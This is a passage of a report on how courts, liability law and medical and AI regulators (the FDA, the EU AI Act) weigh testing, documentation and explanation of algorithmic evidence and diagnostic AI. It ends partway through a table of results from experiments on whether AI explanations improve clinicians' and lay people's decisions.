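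The prosecution argued that the experts did not need the code because many validation studies had already tested the program, often on samples whose contributors were known. The trial judge agreed, but the New Jersey appeal court reversed the decision. It ordered the company to provide the code and the records of its development and testing, under a protective order to keep them confidential.

The court did not rely on the validation studies alone, mainly because people connected with the company or its customers had carried out many of them and because independent reviews of two rival programs had found faults in the code. For example, an expert who examined New York City's program found that it discarded some data in a way its published description did not mention.

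A court can learn from validation how often a program goes wrong on samples like those tested. If most of these contained two people's DNA and the swab from the gun contained four people's, the results may be of little use in the case. An expert can read the code to check whether the program does what its makers claim, including in rare situations that the tests missed. A feature attribution would provide neither kind of information. It might show which parts of the DNA profile raised the likelihood ratio most, but not whether the ratio was right.

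Other courts have required less. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence although the defence had not seen the source code, relying largely on the validation studies and on acceptance among scientists. The approach in *Pickett* seems better where the defence can say what it is looking for. Access under a protective order does the company little harm, and the eight-year estimate is not a good reason to refuse access, since experts do not have to read every line. They can concentrate on the parts that matter to the case and run the program on difficult samples.

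### A federal rule for machine evidence

In these DNA cases, an expert testified about the program and the defence could question that expert. American evidence law has more difficulty with machine output that no expert presents. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the example of an AI diagnostic report which concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If a medical expert testified to this conclusion in federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the side offering the testimony to show that it would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, and came from reliable methods that the expert had applied reliably. If a patient's lawyer submitted the report by itself, Rule 702 might not apply.

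Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. As reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge would have to find that the evidence met Rule 702's four requirements. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

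Few of the lawyers who commented liked the draft. At a hearing in January 2026, according to Above the Law, lawyers who bring class actions and lawyers who defend companies against them were unusually united in opposing it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, covers any computer printout. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis.

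Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence is already being offered without an expert. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, that a search had found no case in which anyone tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions this way. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that it already happens with AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. They could both be right, because a police officer who reports the result of a face recognition search is not using generative AI, and such testimony may never lead to a published ruling.

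Another concern was that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers not to use experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", so that the rule would not cover ordinary printouts. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records one endorsement of the rule, on the ground that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

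In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to apply to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, and kept the four requirements (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The new version adds that a party will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give its opponent fair notice. The definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 statute, is still broad. It arguably includes a thermostat, because it covers machines that make decisions affecting real environments for objectives that people have set.

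Under the committee's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The result would not be automatically inadmissible, because the party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

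The note also lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it;
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

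Most of the list is about testing and access, and only the last item resembles a demand for an explanation. The committee was also concerned that jurors cannot watch an AI system being cross-examined. It suggested that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable merely because a machine produced it. Like the Wisconsin warnings, this one calls for caution without specifying how much, so the opposing side would still need an expert to show where the system fails.

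Some scholars would instead use the rule against *hearsay*, which is, roughly, a witness's report of what someone else said outside court. Judges generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The committee thought the rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for questioning. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University would extend the definition to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A police officer could not then simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Bellin argues that hearsay law already has well-developed exceptions for sorting trustworthy statements from the rest. His approach would suit a chatbot's casual remark better than the output of a DNA program, whose reliability is a technical matter that judges already examine under Rule 702.

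Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the redraft for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then planned an October symposium, where it would consider whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee that supervises the drafters next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Ontario is proceeding with its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules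 on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

For now, American judges have to use the existing rules, which work reasonably well when an expert presents an algorithm's output but poorly when a lay witness does.

### Interpretable models in criminal cases

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin argue in *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023) that the government should carry a heavy burden of justifying any black box it uses in a criminal case. A defendant's constitutional rights are at stake, and they see no good public reason for keeping the method obscure. They think judges and policymakers wrongly assume they must choose between accurate evidence and evidence that people can understand. They extend Rudin's general case for interpretable models to risk scores, face recognition and the analysis of DNA mixtures.

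The argument is very strong for risk scores. The parties in *Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS took account of Loomis's sex. If the court had used something like Rudin's three-rule list for Florida, which relies on age, sex and past offences, Loomis could have worked out his own prediction in a minute. He could also have seen what difference his sex made, and the judges could have ruled on whether that was lawful.

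The argument is harder to apply to DNA. TrueAllele is a statistical model whose general principles are public, and much of its opacity comes from secrecy, which disclosure would fix, and from the length of its code. A method simple enough to follow by hand might be unable to interpret complicated mixtures, and this could hurt innocent people too. A TrueAllele analysis helped free Darryl Pinkins in Indiana in 2016, after he had spent more than two decades in prison for a rape he did not commit. For face recognition, no known short list of rules matches the accuracy of a neural network.

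A defender of black boxes could also say that testing matters more than understanding, as Babic and colleagues argue about medicine. An interpretable model can still be wrong. Rules that predict arrests in Florida may fail in Wisconsin, and being able to read them doesn't help a defendant if the police arrest people in his neighbourhood more often than elsewhere for the same conduct.

However, it is difficult to rely on tests alone in criminal justice. A hospital can keep measuring a model's errors because it usually finds out whether a patient had the disease. A court rarely learns for certain who handled a gun, so the method has to be tested on laboratory samples instead of real cases. Because these tests are indirect, there is more reason to let people inspect the method as well.

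These objections are weaker against Garrett and Rudin's proposal about the burden of proof than against a general ban on black boxes. Under the proposal, prosecutors who wanted to use a black box would have to show that it outperformed the interpretable alternatives on cases like the one being tried. They might be able to show this for a complicated DNA mixture, but probably not for a risk score based on a defendant's age and record.

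### Who pays when a system causes harm

Suppose a diagnostic system labels a patient's scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The patient can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In many countries the patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product without proving negligence.

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that the system's explainability affects both claims. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis and no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", whose conclusions a doctor can review like those of another doctor. In their model of the Oracle, a doctor who rejects correct advice bears the whole loss, L. A doctor who follows wrong advice may be able to share the loss with the manufacturer, because the system's agreement suggests that the mistake was a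 reasonable one. If *s* is the doctor's share and *p* the probability that the advice is right, the expected costs are

following the advice: (1 − p) × s × L

rejecting the advice: p × L

Following the advice has a lower expected cost for the doctor whenever p, the probability that it is right, is greater than s / (1 + s), where s is the doctor's share of the loss if they follow wrong advice. If that share is half, the threshold is one third. Suppose the loss is £100,000 and the doctor, having examined the patient, thinks there is only a 40% chance that the system is right. The expected cost is £30,000 for following the advice (60% of £50,000) and £40,000 for rejecting it (40% of £100,000), so the doctor expects to save money by following advice that is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors choose treatments to avoid lawsuits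 and not because they are best for the patient.

This simple model assumes that every mistake leads to a successful claim, and that a doctor who rejects wrong advice is always right. Opacity appears to be only part of the problem, because the incentive to follow bad advice arises when the doctor bears less of the loss for a mistake made by agreeing with the machine. If the doctor bore the full loss for either kind of mistake, the threshold would be one half, and the doctor would do best by choosing the more likely diagnosis.

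Explainability could reduce this discount. A doctor cannot easily claim to have acted reasonably if any careful colleague would have spotted the mistake from the system's explanation, for example because it showed that the system had used last year's scan. Doctors may therefore have to pay damages more often when a system is explainable. This seems fair if the explanation is true and the doctor had time to read it. If the explanation was false but convincing, the doctor has a good argument that the manufacturer should pay for misleading them.

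Opacity can also make it harder for a patient to win a claim against the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016. One common explanation is the cost of litigation, which grows with technical complexity. A patient may sue the doctor instead because it is easier. The parties could also dispute whether a system that misses a tumour is legally defective, because the European test concerns safety and a missed diagnosis might count only as poor performance.

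The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help patients harmed by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer of an opaque system may then have to prove that the system worked properly, which gives the manufacturer a financial reason to keep good records and perhaps to make the system easier to explain.

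An expert witness in the cancer case would need the version of the system that the hospital was using on the day, since a later update may behave differently. The expert would also need the scan as the system received it, a record of what appeared on the doctor's screen, and the manufacturer's instructions. The expert could then rerun the system on the scan and check whether small changes, such as a different contrast setting, altered the result. Validation results for similar patients and scanners would show whether the manufacturer or the hospital should have expected the mistake.

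A heat map from the original diagnosis could suggest what else to test, but it would not by itself establish that the system was defective or that a careful doctor should have overruled it.

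## How medical and AI regulators decide: testing, documentation and explanation

A court usually looks at a diagnostic system after it has harmed someone. A regulator has to decide beforehand whether a company may sell the system, and can ask the company to test it, document how engineers built it, or explain its conclusions. Medicine has long experience with this choice, because doctors have often prescribed drugs when nobody could explain how they worked.

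### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it works remains uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can calculate from well-tested theory whether a bridge will hold, so a good explanation of the design is also good evidence that it is safe. Medical theories are much less complete, and acting on a plausible one can do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to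 people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early because more people in the treated group than in the control group were getting lung cancer and dying.

London applies the same reasoning to a well-known study of pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than the alternatives, but rated asthmatic patients as safer than other patients. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk of death under normal hospital care. He argues that it would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed that care, which could not be determined from its data.

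This is a good reply, but somebody first had to notice the problem, which Caruana's team did by reading a rule that a simpler model had learned from the same records. A hospital with only the neural network might have tested it on past patients, found it accurate, and started sending asthmatic patients home.

London proposes approving each system for a specific task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets, then run trials comparing it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models even when they are less accurate, because some patients would die of diseases that a more accurate model would have caught.

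In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion by examining explanation methods. They argued that these methods cannot yet support decisions about individual patients, and called instead for thorough internal validation, on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation, on patients from elsewhere. They also worried that a heat map shows a doctor which part of a scan mattered but not why, and that the doctor may assume it supports whatever diagnosis already seemed likely.

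The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Pharmacists dispense the same molecule that researchers tested, but a hospital may be using a later version of a model than the one in the published study. Even an unchanged model can receive different inputs when the hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it records diagnoses.

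Moving a model to a new setting can also change what its results mean. Suppose a program detects 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 69% of the people it flags are ill. In a general practice where only 2% have it, the figure is about 16%. The program's detection and clearance rates are the same in both places, but a family doctor who treated every flag as a diagnosis would be wrong about five times out of six.

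A good overall result can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a trial includes 1,000 people with the disease, and the program detects 94% of 950 of them but only 60% of the other 50, its overall detection rate is still 92%. Even if the researchers analyzed those 50 separately, the confidence interval for the group's detection rate would run from about 46% to 74%, so they would know that the program did worse in this group but not precisely how much worse.

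Drugs have similar problems. London points out that the patients doctors treat often differ from those in trials, and doctors have to guess how age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect. But pharmacologists usually know some of the groups at risk, such as people with weak kidneys. A model might fail on patients whose scans came from one brand of machine, and nobody would think to list them as a medical subgroup. An explanation that highlighted the machine's label could reveal the problem, but so could comparing the model's results across machines.

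The quality of the evidence matters more to the analogy than these differences do. Doctors are entitled to use lithium without knowing how it works because trials showed that patients did better on it. Showing that a program labels old scans correctly doesn't establish that patients do better when doctors use it, since the doctors might ignore it or follow its mistakes. London's argument therefore supports a system tested in the kind of trial London recommends much more strongly than one with only a high accuracy score.

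In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that some criticisms of explainable AI methods are valid. But they argue that explainable AI helps prevent a loss of control over medical systems, and that clinical validation alone cannot prevent it. For example, a hospital's program might begin flagging twice as many patients after a software update. Last year's validation results would not show whether the patients or the program had changed, so engineers would need some way to investigate.

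Critics also complain that explanations simplify the model too much. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, records the reply that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it helps people understand real gases. This is a fair point about explanation in general, but physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, for instance at high pressure. A doctor who receives SHAP values for one patient usually has no such guide to when those values are wrong.

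### What the FDA asks of a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which means that it has the same use and is about as safe and effective. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through a separate process, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical evidence.

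None of these routes generally requires the maker to explain why a model gave a particular output. A company can get clearance for a neural network that nobody can interpret if it performs well enough in tests. This resembles London's proposal, but the standard is lower than the one that justified using unexplained drugs. Clearance often rests on a comparison with an earlier device, and the company may not have to show that patients live longer or recover faster.

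The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, says companies' submissions should describe their data and model, report how well the device performs, including in relevant subgroups, and include a plan for what happens after launch. The appendices cover tests of whether people can use the device properly, and give an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. The agency aims to finish this guidance during its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Like other FDA guidance, it would make nonbinding recommendations.

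The FDA has dealt more directly with updates. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can ask the agency to approve certain future changes along with the original device. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they could create. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans might propose to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test images. If the company keeps to the plan, it does not need a new submission for each update.

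This partly repairs the drug analogy, since the agency assesses a procedure for changing the model as well as one version of it. But the procedure covers only changes that the company makes. A hospital might also start admitting older patients, so someone still has to monitor the model's performance after the sale.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this system. A program that looks for one disease is either right or wrong about each scan, but a chatbot can receive any question and phrase its answer in countless ways, so no test set covers everything it might do. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper classifies devices by how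 independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses, broadly supports this approach and notes that the devices range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The FDA plans to draft formal guidance on generative AI in the same fiscal year, Taylor reports, so its position is not yet settled.

### Advice that a doctor can check

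Explanation has a much larger role in deciding which software the FDA regulates as a device in the first place. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors, known as clinical decision support. The statute, available from govinfo, the US government's publication service, sets four conditions:

- the program does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces;
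- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

Much medical AI fails the first condition, whatever explanation comes with it. A program that reads X-rays remains a device even if its heat maps are perfect. The fourth condition matters for software that works from ordinary records, where it can determine whether a company has to go to the FDA at all.

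The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the latest guidance on the exemption, describes what a doctor needs for an independent review. The company should state what the program is for and which inputs it uses, and describe in plain language how it developed the program, what data it used and how well the program did in clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. For each patient, the program should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing. The agency adds that understanding how the program applied its logic to each patient helps doctors.

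In one example from the guidance, a program recommends chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor how its makers chose the studies, provides the full reports, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The doctor could read the studies and disagree with the ranking, so the program qualifies for the exemption if it meets the other conditions.

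The other program recommends what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. It works from the radiologist's written report and other records, and its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the records it used, whether its makers tested it on separate and representative data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Only the last of these requires an explanation in the technical sense. Better documentation could provide the other two, even if the model were a black box.

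The FDA also does not think a doctor can independently review advice about an urgent decision, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine without considering other information. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device however clear its explanations are. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may be exempt from regulation, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours is not. The kidney software described earlier, which predicts failure over the next two days, would probably be a device too.

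Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance changed. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and find it unusual that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. Under the guidance, a program that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A program that names one antibiotic for a doctor to consider can now reach hospitals without FDA review, and the doctor may have no alternatives to compare it with.

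Different people do the checking under the two routes. FDA staff review evidence of how well a device works, and a doctor may never learn how it reaches its conclusions. No one at the agency has to review the evidence for exempt software, because Congress expected each doctor to judge the advice. An explanation can therefore replace government review of testing, although the guidance expects the company to tell doctors about its tests.

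This arrangement makes sense for the chemotherapy program, because an oncologist can read a clinical study. It looks riskier if a company uses a post hoc explanation to show doctors which variables mattered. The company has a financial reason to offer an explanation that keeps its product out of the device rules, and the guidance does not set out a test of fidelity. The doctor could receive a clear list of variables that does not match what the model does, as could happen when a bank chooses its own explanation method.

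Under the statute, the exemption also depends on what the company intends. A program can qualify because it enables careful review, even if most doctors glance at the first recommendation and accept it. The FDA recommends usability testing in some cases, and the experiments in the next section suggest what it might find. To show that its program deserves the exemption, a company could have doctors use it on cases where some of the advice is wrong and count how often they notice.

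Congress allowed the FDA to bring exempt software back under the device rules. To do so, the agency must find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. But the agency may not learn that a program is dangerous if it never reviewed the program and no one was required to collect the results.

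### What the AI Act requires, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act relies on both testing and documentation, and requires different information for different audiences. Its main duties fall on *providers*, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses such a system, such as a hospital or bank. The 2024 version of the Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The EU has since postponed these duties, but they show what European regulators expect to need.

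| Article | What the provider supplies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation | Authorities and outside assessors |
| 13 | Instructions and other information for interpreting the output | The deployer |
| 14 | Features that allow human oversight | The people who oversee the system |
| 74(13) | Source code, in limited circumstances | The market surveillance authority |

The technical documentation gives the fullest account of the system. The provider must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it is designed to optimise, where its data came from, and how accurate it is for particular groups. Test reports must be dated and signed. The reasons for design choices are close to what this report calls justification. For instance, a provider that trained a model on hospital costs would have to say why costs were a suitable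 measure of illness.

Authorities will not always read this file before the system is in use. An outside body assesses most high-risk medical devices, but a provider of credit-scoring software generally checks its own compliance and keeps the file in case an authority asks for it. A bad reason for a design choice could therefore go unnoticed by authorities until someone complained.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they need to describe features that help explain its output only "where applicable". The Act does not name SHAP or any other explanation method.

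It is unclear what interpreting an output requires. In one sense, a doctor can interpret a 30% risk of kidney failure if the instructions say that about 30 in 100 such patients went on to have it, and that the figure is less reliable for people over 80. On this reading, a well-validated black box could comply. A stricter reading would require the doctor to know which facts about the patient produced the 30%. The first reading seems closer to the text, because Article 13 treats explanatory features as something a system may or may not have. However, a court might expect more if the instructions give the doctor no way to tell a sensible output from a bad one.

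Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, and remain aware that they may be relying on it too much (automation bias). They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, or stop the system. Explanations have a practical purpose here, since it is hard to know when to overrule a system that shows only a number. But the article also assumes that supervisors who are aware of automation bias can resist it, and that assumption needs evidence.

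Under the Act, an authority can get access to a system's source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have first tried testing and auditing with the provider's data and documentation and found them insufficient. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* took a different approach when it ordered access to the DNA program's code even though the prosecution already had many validation studies.

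The AI Act's order is reasonable for neural networks. The code that trains a network might be short, and reading it would reveal little about why the finished model flagged a particular scan. An authority would usually learn more from running the system on new cases or from the training data, which Article 74 also lets it examine where relevant. Code matters more if the authority suspects that the provider added a hidden rule or that the program handles missing data badly.

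Patients receive nothing under these four articles. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover most medical devices, because it applies only to systems on a separate list. Patients therefore depend on the hospital to read the instructions and the authority to ask for the right documents, or on data protection law and their doctor.

### Whether vetting by public bodies is enough

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure thinks this kind of reliance on experts falls short of what a democracy owes its citizens. Maclure argued in 2021 from *public reason*, an idea John Rawls made central to political philosophy. It holds that people who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons those others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or view of life. Because health is a vital interest, Maclure argues that organisations using algorithms to make decisions about it should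 have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify those decisions.

Maclure argues that comparing one person's mind with one machine is a mistake, in response to the objection that doctors and officials cannot fully explain their own thinking either. Human institutions make up for the limits of individual reasoning by requiring people to argue in public, write down their reasons and submit to appeals. In Maclure's view, nothing comparable exists for an opaque model, because engineers cannot translate its code into reasons that a citizen could assess.

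Michael Da Silva defends using medical AI that nobody can explain, at least when the risk is lower, and presents Maclure with a dilemma. If public reason requires people to know how a model works, the requirement is hard to justify because explanation methods are unreliable and medicine often does without such knowledge. If public reason requires only good reasons for allowing the model's use, a public body can give those reasons even for a black box.

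Da Silva accepts Maclure's emphasis on institutions but uses it to support the opposite conclusion. Before a medical tool reaches a patient in a country such as Canada, an ethics board may review the research, the device regulator examines its safety and effectiveness, and a province may study whether it is worth paying for. Doctors must then follow professional guidelines, and patients can sue doctors who do not take proper care. At each stage, somebody has to give reasons that others can challenge, such as trial results or the cost of the alternative, but nobody has to explain the model's inner workings.

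Da Silva illustrates the disagreement with a hypothetical tool that has met high standards on varied groups of patients, continues to do so on new data, and leads to better long-term results than the average doctor's advice. A SHAP analysis then produces strange reasons for the tool's recommendations. Da Silva would investigate but leave the tool on the market. This seems right, since withdrawing it would harm patients because of an explanation that may be wrong.

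Maclure's position is stronger when a health service uses a model to decide which patients are treated first. Evidence that the model works well on average gives a patient like Tom, who is low in the kidney queue, little basis for challenging his place. Da Silva thinks public reason does not require strong explainability even for rationing. Tom's case mostly supports this view, because the hospital could tell him the facts and criteria behind his ranking without explaining the model's internal workings.

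Da Silva's defence depends on the public bodies doing their work well, and Da Silva admits that their standards of evidence are often too low. Da Silva and co-authors have called for stricter tests before sale for models that keep learning, and for regular independent audits afterwards. Da Silva argues that weak regulation is a reason to improve regulation for all medical products, not to ban unexplained AI in particular.

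That argument does not apply to American software that is not reviewed as a medical device. Hospitals and professional bodies may still check this software, but they do not have to follow the FDA's standards. The case for giving doctors a true and usable account of each recommendation is stronger for these programs than for a device that has passed a good clinical trial.

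## Experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

In the United States, some medical software is exempt from FDA review because doctors can check the basis of its advice. The EU's AI Act similarly relies on the people who supervise a system to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation, and counting how often they still reach the right diagnosis.

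Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked hospital clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians from 13 American states took part and each assessed nine cases. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

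Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than they were alone. Models that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. This is discouraging, because an explanation ought to be most useful when a model consistently relies on the wrong thing.

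### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They measure trust with a questionnaire, asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". They measure reliance by how far the model's advice changes a person's answer. One common measure, the weight of advice, is

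(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer, who takes ultrasound scans, judges a fetus to be 20 weeks old. The model's estimate is 24 weeks, and she changes her answer to 23. She has moved three of the four weeks towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

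Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a person moves towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or doesn't when it was worse. If the fetus is 23 weeks old, the sonographer was right to move, and staying at 20 would have been under-reliance. If it is 21 weeks old, her first estimate was better than the model's, so moving was over-reliance. Automation bias counts as over-reliance under this definition.

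A clinician can score highly for appropriate reliance without using good judgement. If a model is better than the sonographer on 80% of scans, she can score 80% by following it blindly. Researchers who ask clinicians for a diagnosis instead of a number therefore often report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with both its estimates and its explanations. Each stage had 65 images, with at least a day between stages.

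The model was a version of the comparison network Rudin recommends for images. The explanation clinicians saw for an estimate of about 30 weeks was, in effect, that part of the fetus's head looked like part of a 30-week head from the training data. The model used these comparisons to calculate its estimate, so fidelity was less of a concern than with a heat map from a separate program.

The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days when explanations were added. The model's own error was 9.4 days. Its estimates clearly helped, but the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant. The paper lists how much explanations changed each of the ten clinicians' errors, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from those figures runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanations might therefore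 have been quite useful or slightly harmful.

The clinicians also reacted very differently to the explanations. With explanations, two improved by about a week, while two others got worse by more than four days. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. One said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another did not find them useful and said proof of the algorithm's accuracy was explanation enough.

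On average, explanations did not significantly change trust or reliance. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so the clinicians would mostly have done better by following the model more. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

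### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors each viewed 12 photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main figures from the published article, as given in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint.

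Lay people had to say whether a mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. The AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs and wrong about two. Each participant saw its answer in one of four forms:

- the answer and the AI's confidence in it, with no explanation;
- a heat map of the areas that affected the answer;
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI's answer;
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

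On average, lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each form of advice.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
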